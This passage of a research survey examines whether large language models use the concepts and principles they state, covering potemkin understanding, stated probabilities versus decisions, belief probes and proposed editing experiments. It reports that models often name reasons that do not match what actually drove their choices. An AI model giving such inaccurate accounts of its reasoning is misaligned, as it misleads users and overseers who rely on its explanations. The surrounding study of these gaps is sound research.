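Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

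A model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does. In the paper's formal version, an interpretation *f* labels each possible example or definition *x* as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone but not for some *x* outside it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

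They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly:

- **Classifying** meant deciding whether an example was an instance of the concept. The reported failure rate is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 equals guessing, so the models got about 28% of these questions wrong.
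- **Generating** meant writing an instance that met certain constraints. The models failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing** meant changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The models again failed 40% of the time.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. To measure such conflicts, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what they had written as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time.

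The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than people's scores on the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. The researchers partly address this by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, before they credit it with understanding. Performance on further examples was only modestly better under this stricter test.

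A microtheory records what a model can state, and stating principles is the task these models did well. GPT-4 does more than that in science, since it answers nearly all the exam questions correctly. But those questions were written for people, and a model might answer them correctly and still fail at a less familiar task, such as finding the flaw in a badly designed experiment.

The gap between stating and applying also depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) covers theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people know and want. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the models did much better on explicit questions than on applied ones. On OpenToM, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on DynToM, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. Help in the prompt or further training removed some failures, so the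 models could sometimes apply what they knew but did not do so by default.

### Stated beliefs and actual choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) compares what models state with what they choose. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely a disease was. In a separate conversation, each model had to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

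Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but, in the separate conversations, diagnoses it in 40 of them. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, those 40 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60. If they have it more often, the model based its diagnoses on information that its stated probability left out.

In all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, knowing the model's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease. The reduction was small for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, averaging about 5% to 6%. For Llama 4 Scout it averaged 15%. The researchers also tested whether the choices moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, while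 the other six were compatible with a weak relationship.

Smolin and Wilder came closer to a real prediction test, and they included newer models such as GPT-5.6. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case. They then used *z* to predict the other answers, with a simple rule for each decision:

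log-odds of choosing the action = *α* + *β* × (log-odds of *z*)

Here *α* and *β* are constants fitted to other cases, and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power above chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

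These results are good evidence that strong models act consistently on their judgment of a case. They are weaker evidence that models use the principles they state, because the researchers predicted answers about a patient from other answers about the same patient, whereas a microtheory would have to predict answers about new cases from general statements. The judgments also depended on the reasoning the model had just written. In two models, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case.

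*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that size alone did not make models more consistent either. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, examined the reasons models give for their choices. In one task, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a regression to the model's earlier choices to give each attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution to a new choice is its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings on that attribute. If safety has a weight of 1.2 and one drug is two levels safer, safety adds 2.4 in that drug's favor. The researchers counted the attribute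 that contributes most to the predicted choice as its driver.

Across eight model settings and three subjects, the regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one the regression identified as the driver only 61% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time. The models' reasons were informative but often wrong about what drove the choice. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the regression, which mispredicted a fifth of the choices and can easily pick the wrong driver when two attributes contribute almost equally. Reasoning before answering raised the match for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 in all three subjects, but the reasoning version of Ministral 3 did worse than the ordinary one.

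If a model can misreport why it chose one drug over another, it may also misreport which scientific principles it uses. GPT-4 may have listed the principles that usually appear in explanations, whether or not it uses them to answer questions.

### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs at the core

Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal activations instead. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal pattern belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies these criteria with probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations. The probes distinguished true from false statements well in large models. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' behavior,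 which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Earlier probes had done worse, and *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* reports that two well-known methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways".

The steering result goes beyond comparing outputs, because the researchers intervened in the model and observed the effect. But it concerns the general question of whether a model treats statements as true. It does not show that a model uses the law of gravity when it predicts that a pencil will fall.

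In an older study, *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) asked whether models hold on to general principles more firmly than to other claims, as people tend to. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed another planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Kim and Thorne built 1,709 tests of this kind from WorldTree facts. Each test paired a fact, such as "sharks live in oceans", with an observation against it, such as a shark in a freshwater lake.

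GPT-4 kept the general fact in 79.5% of cases when it had to pick the better explanation, but in only 15.6% when it had to pick which of two statements to revise. Three of the five people who did the revision task kept the fact more than half the time, and the other two kept it more often than GPT-4 did.

I wouldn't conclude much about GPT-4's core beliefs from this. The alternative to revising the fact was often an awkward negative statement, such as that there was no mistake in the observation. The smallest Flan-T5 model protected the fact in 81.3% of the revision tests and the largest in 7.1%, which suggests that the wording of the task mattered a lot. Some of the facts also deserved revision, since a few sharks do live in fresh water. The study does show that a model can seem committed to a principle in one task and ready to drop it in another.

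### Predicting the answers, then changing a statement

Two further experiments would test more directly whether a microtheory describes how a model answers. Weir and colleagues did neither.

In the first test, researchers would record the model's answers to new questions without showing it the microtheory. Someone else would then try to predict those answers from the microtheory. The model's mistakes matter most, because a person who ignored the microtheory and answered every question correctly would match GPT-4 about 96% of the time. The researchers could tell this person which questions the model got wrong and ask which of the three wrong options it chose. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

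The model would probably get only about nine of the 249 science test questions wrong. With so few mistakes, the predictions would have to beat guessing by about 31 percentage points to exceed the sampling error. On the 2,590 questions in ARC's Challenge set, the model would make about 96 mistakes, which would reduce the required margin to about 9 points. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they would need a harder exam. The statements would also have to come from proofs of the model's own answers instead of the correct ones.

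Some wrong options tempt almost everyone, so the researchers would need a second group who made predictions without the microtheory. Using a language model to make the predictions would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can predict the answer without using the explanation. Giving the predictor a microtheory from an unrelated topic would help to detect this.

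In the second experiment, the model's prompt would contain the microtheory with one statement changed. For example, the researchers could write that a heavier object needs less force for the same deceleration. An answer should change if all of the engine's bases for it include the original statement. The answer about the truck should therefore change, while an answer about inherited traits should not.

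*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) discusses a demanding definition of knowledge, under which believing a sentence includes believing everything that follows from it. So if researchers edit a model so that it gives a different team for Lionel Messi, its answers about his league and country of residence should change too. With a microtheory, researchers could apply this kind of check to principles as well as single facts. They would have to change every version of a principle, because the model could use any that remained.

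A model's answer could also change for reasons unrelated to the principle. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements about invented things into the prompts of 16 models, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." In the worst case, a model then rejected 36.3% of the true statements it had previously accepted, although an invented city has no bearing on where real cities are. Statements from well-known fiction had a smaller effect. The editing test would therefore need control prompts, some with an irrelevant change and others that reword the principle without changing its meaning.

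An unchanged answer would be ambiguous too, because a model that still answers "the truck" may not rely on the principle, or may rely on it so firmly that it ignores the false version. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that larger models and those trained to follow instructions tend to go along less with beliefs stated in the prompt, and that the wording of the belief affects the result. Telling the model to reason about an imaginary world where the false version is true would make it less likely that the model is simply ignoring it.

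Even a clear success would show only that the model can use a principle stated in its prompt. GPT-4 already did that with the scrambled kinship rules in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. To test whether the model uses the principle when the prompt doesn't state it, researchers would have to change the model internally, as Mendozza and Søgaard did, but target that one principle instead of truth in general. They could then check whether the answers that depend on the principle change while the others stay the same.
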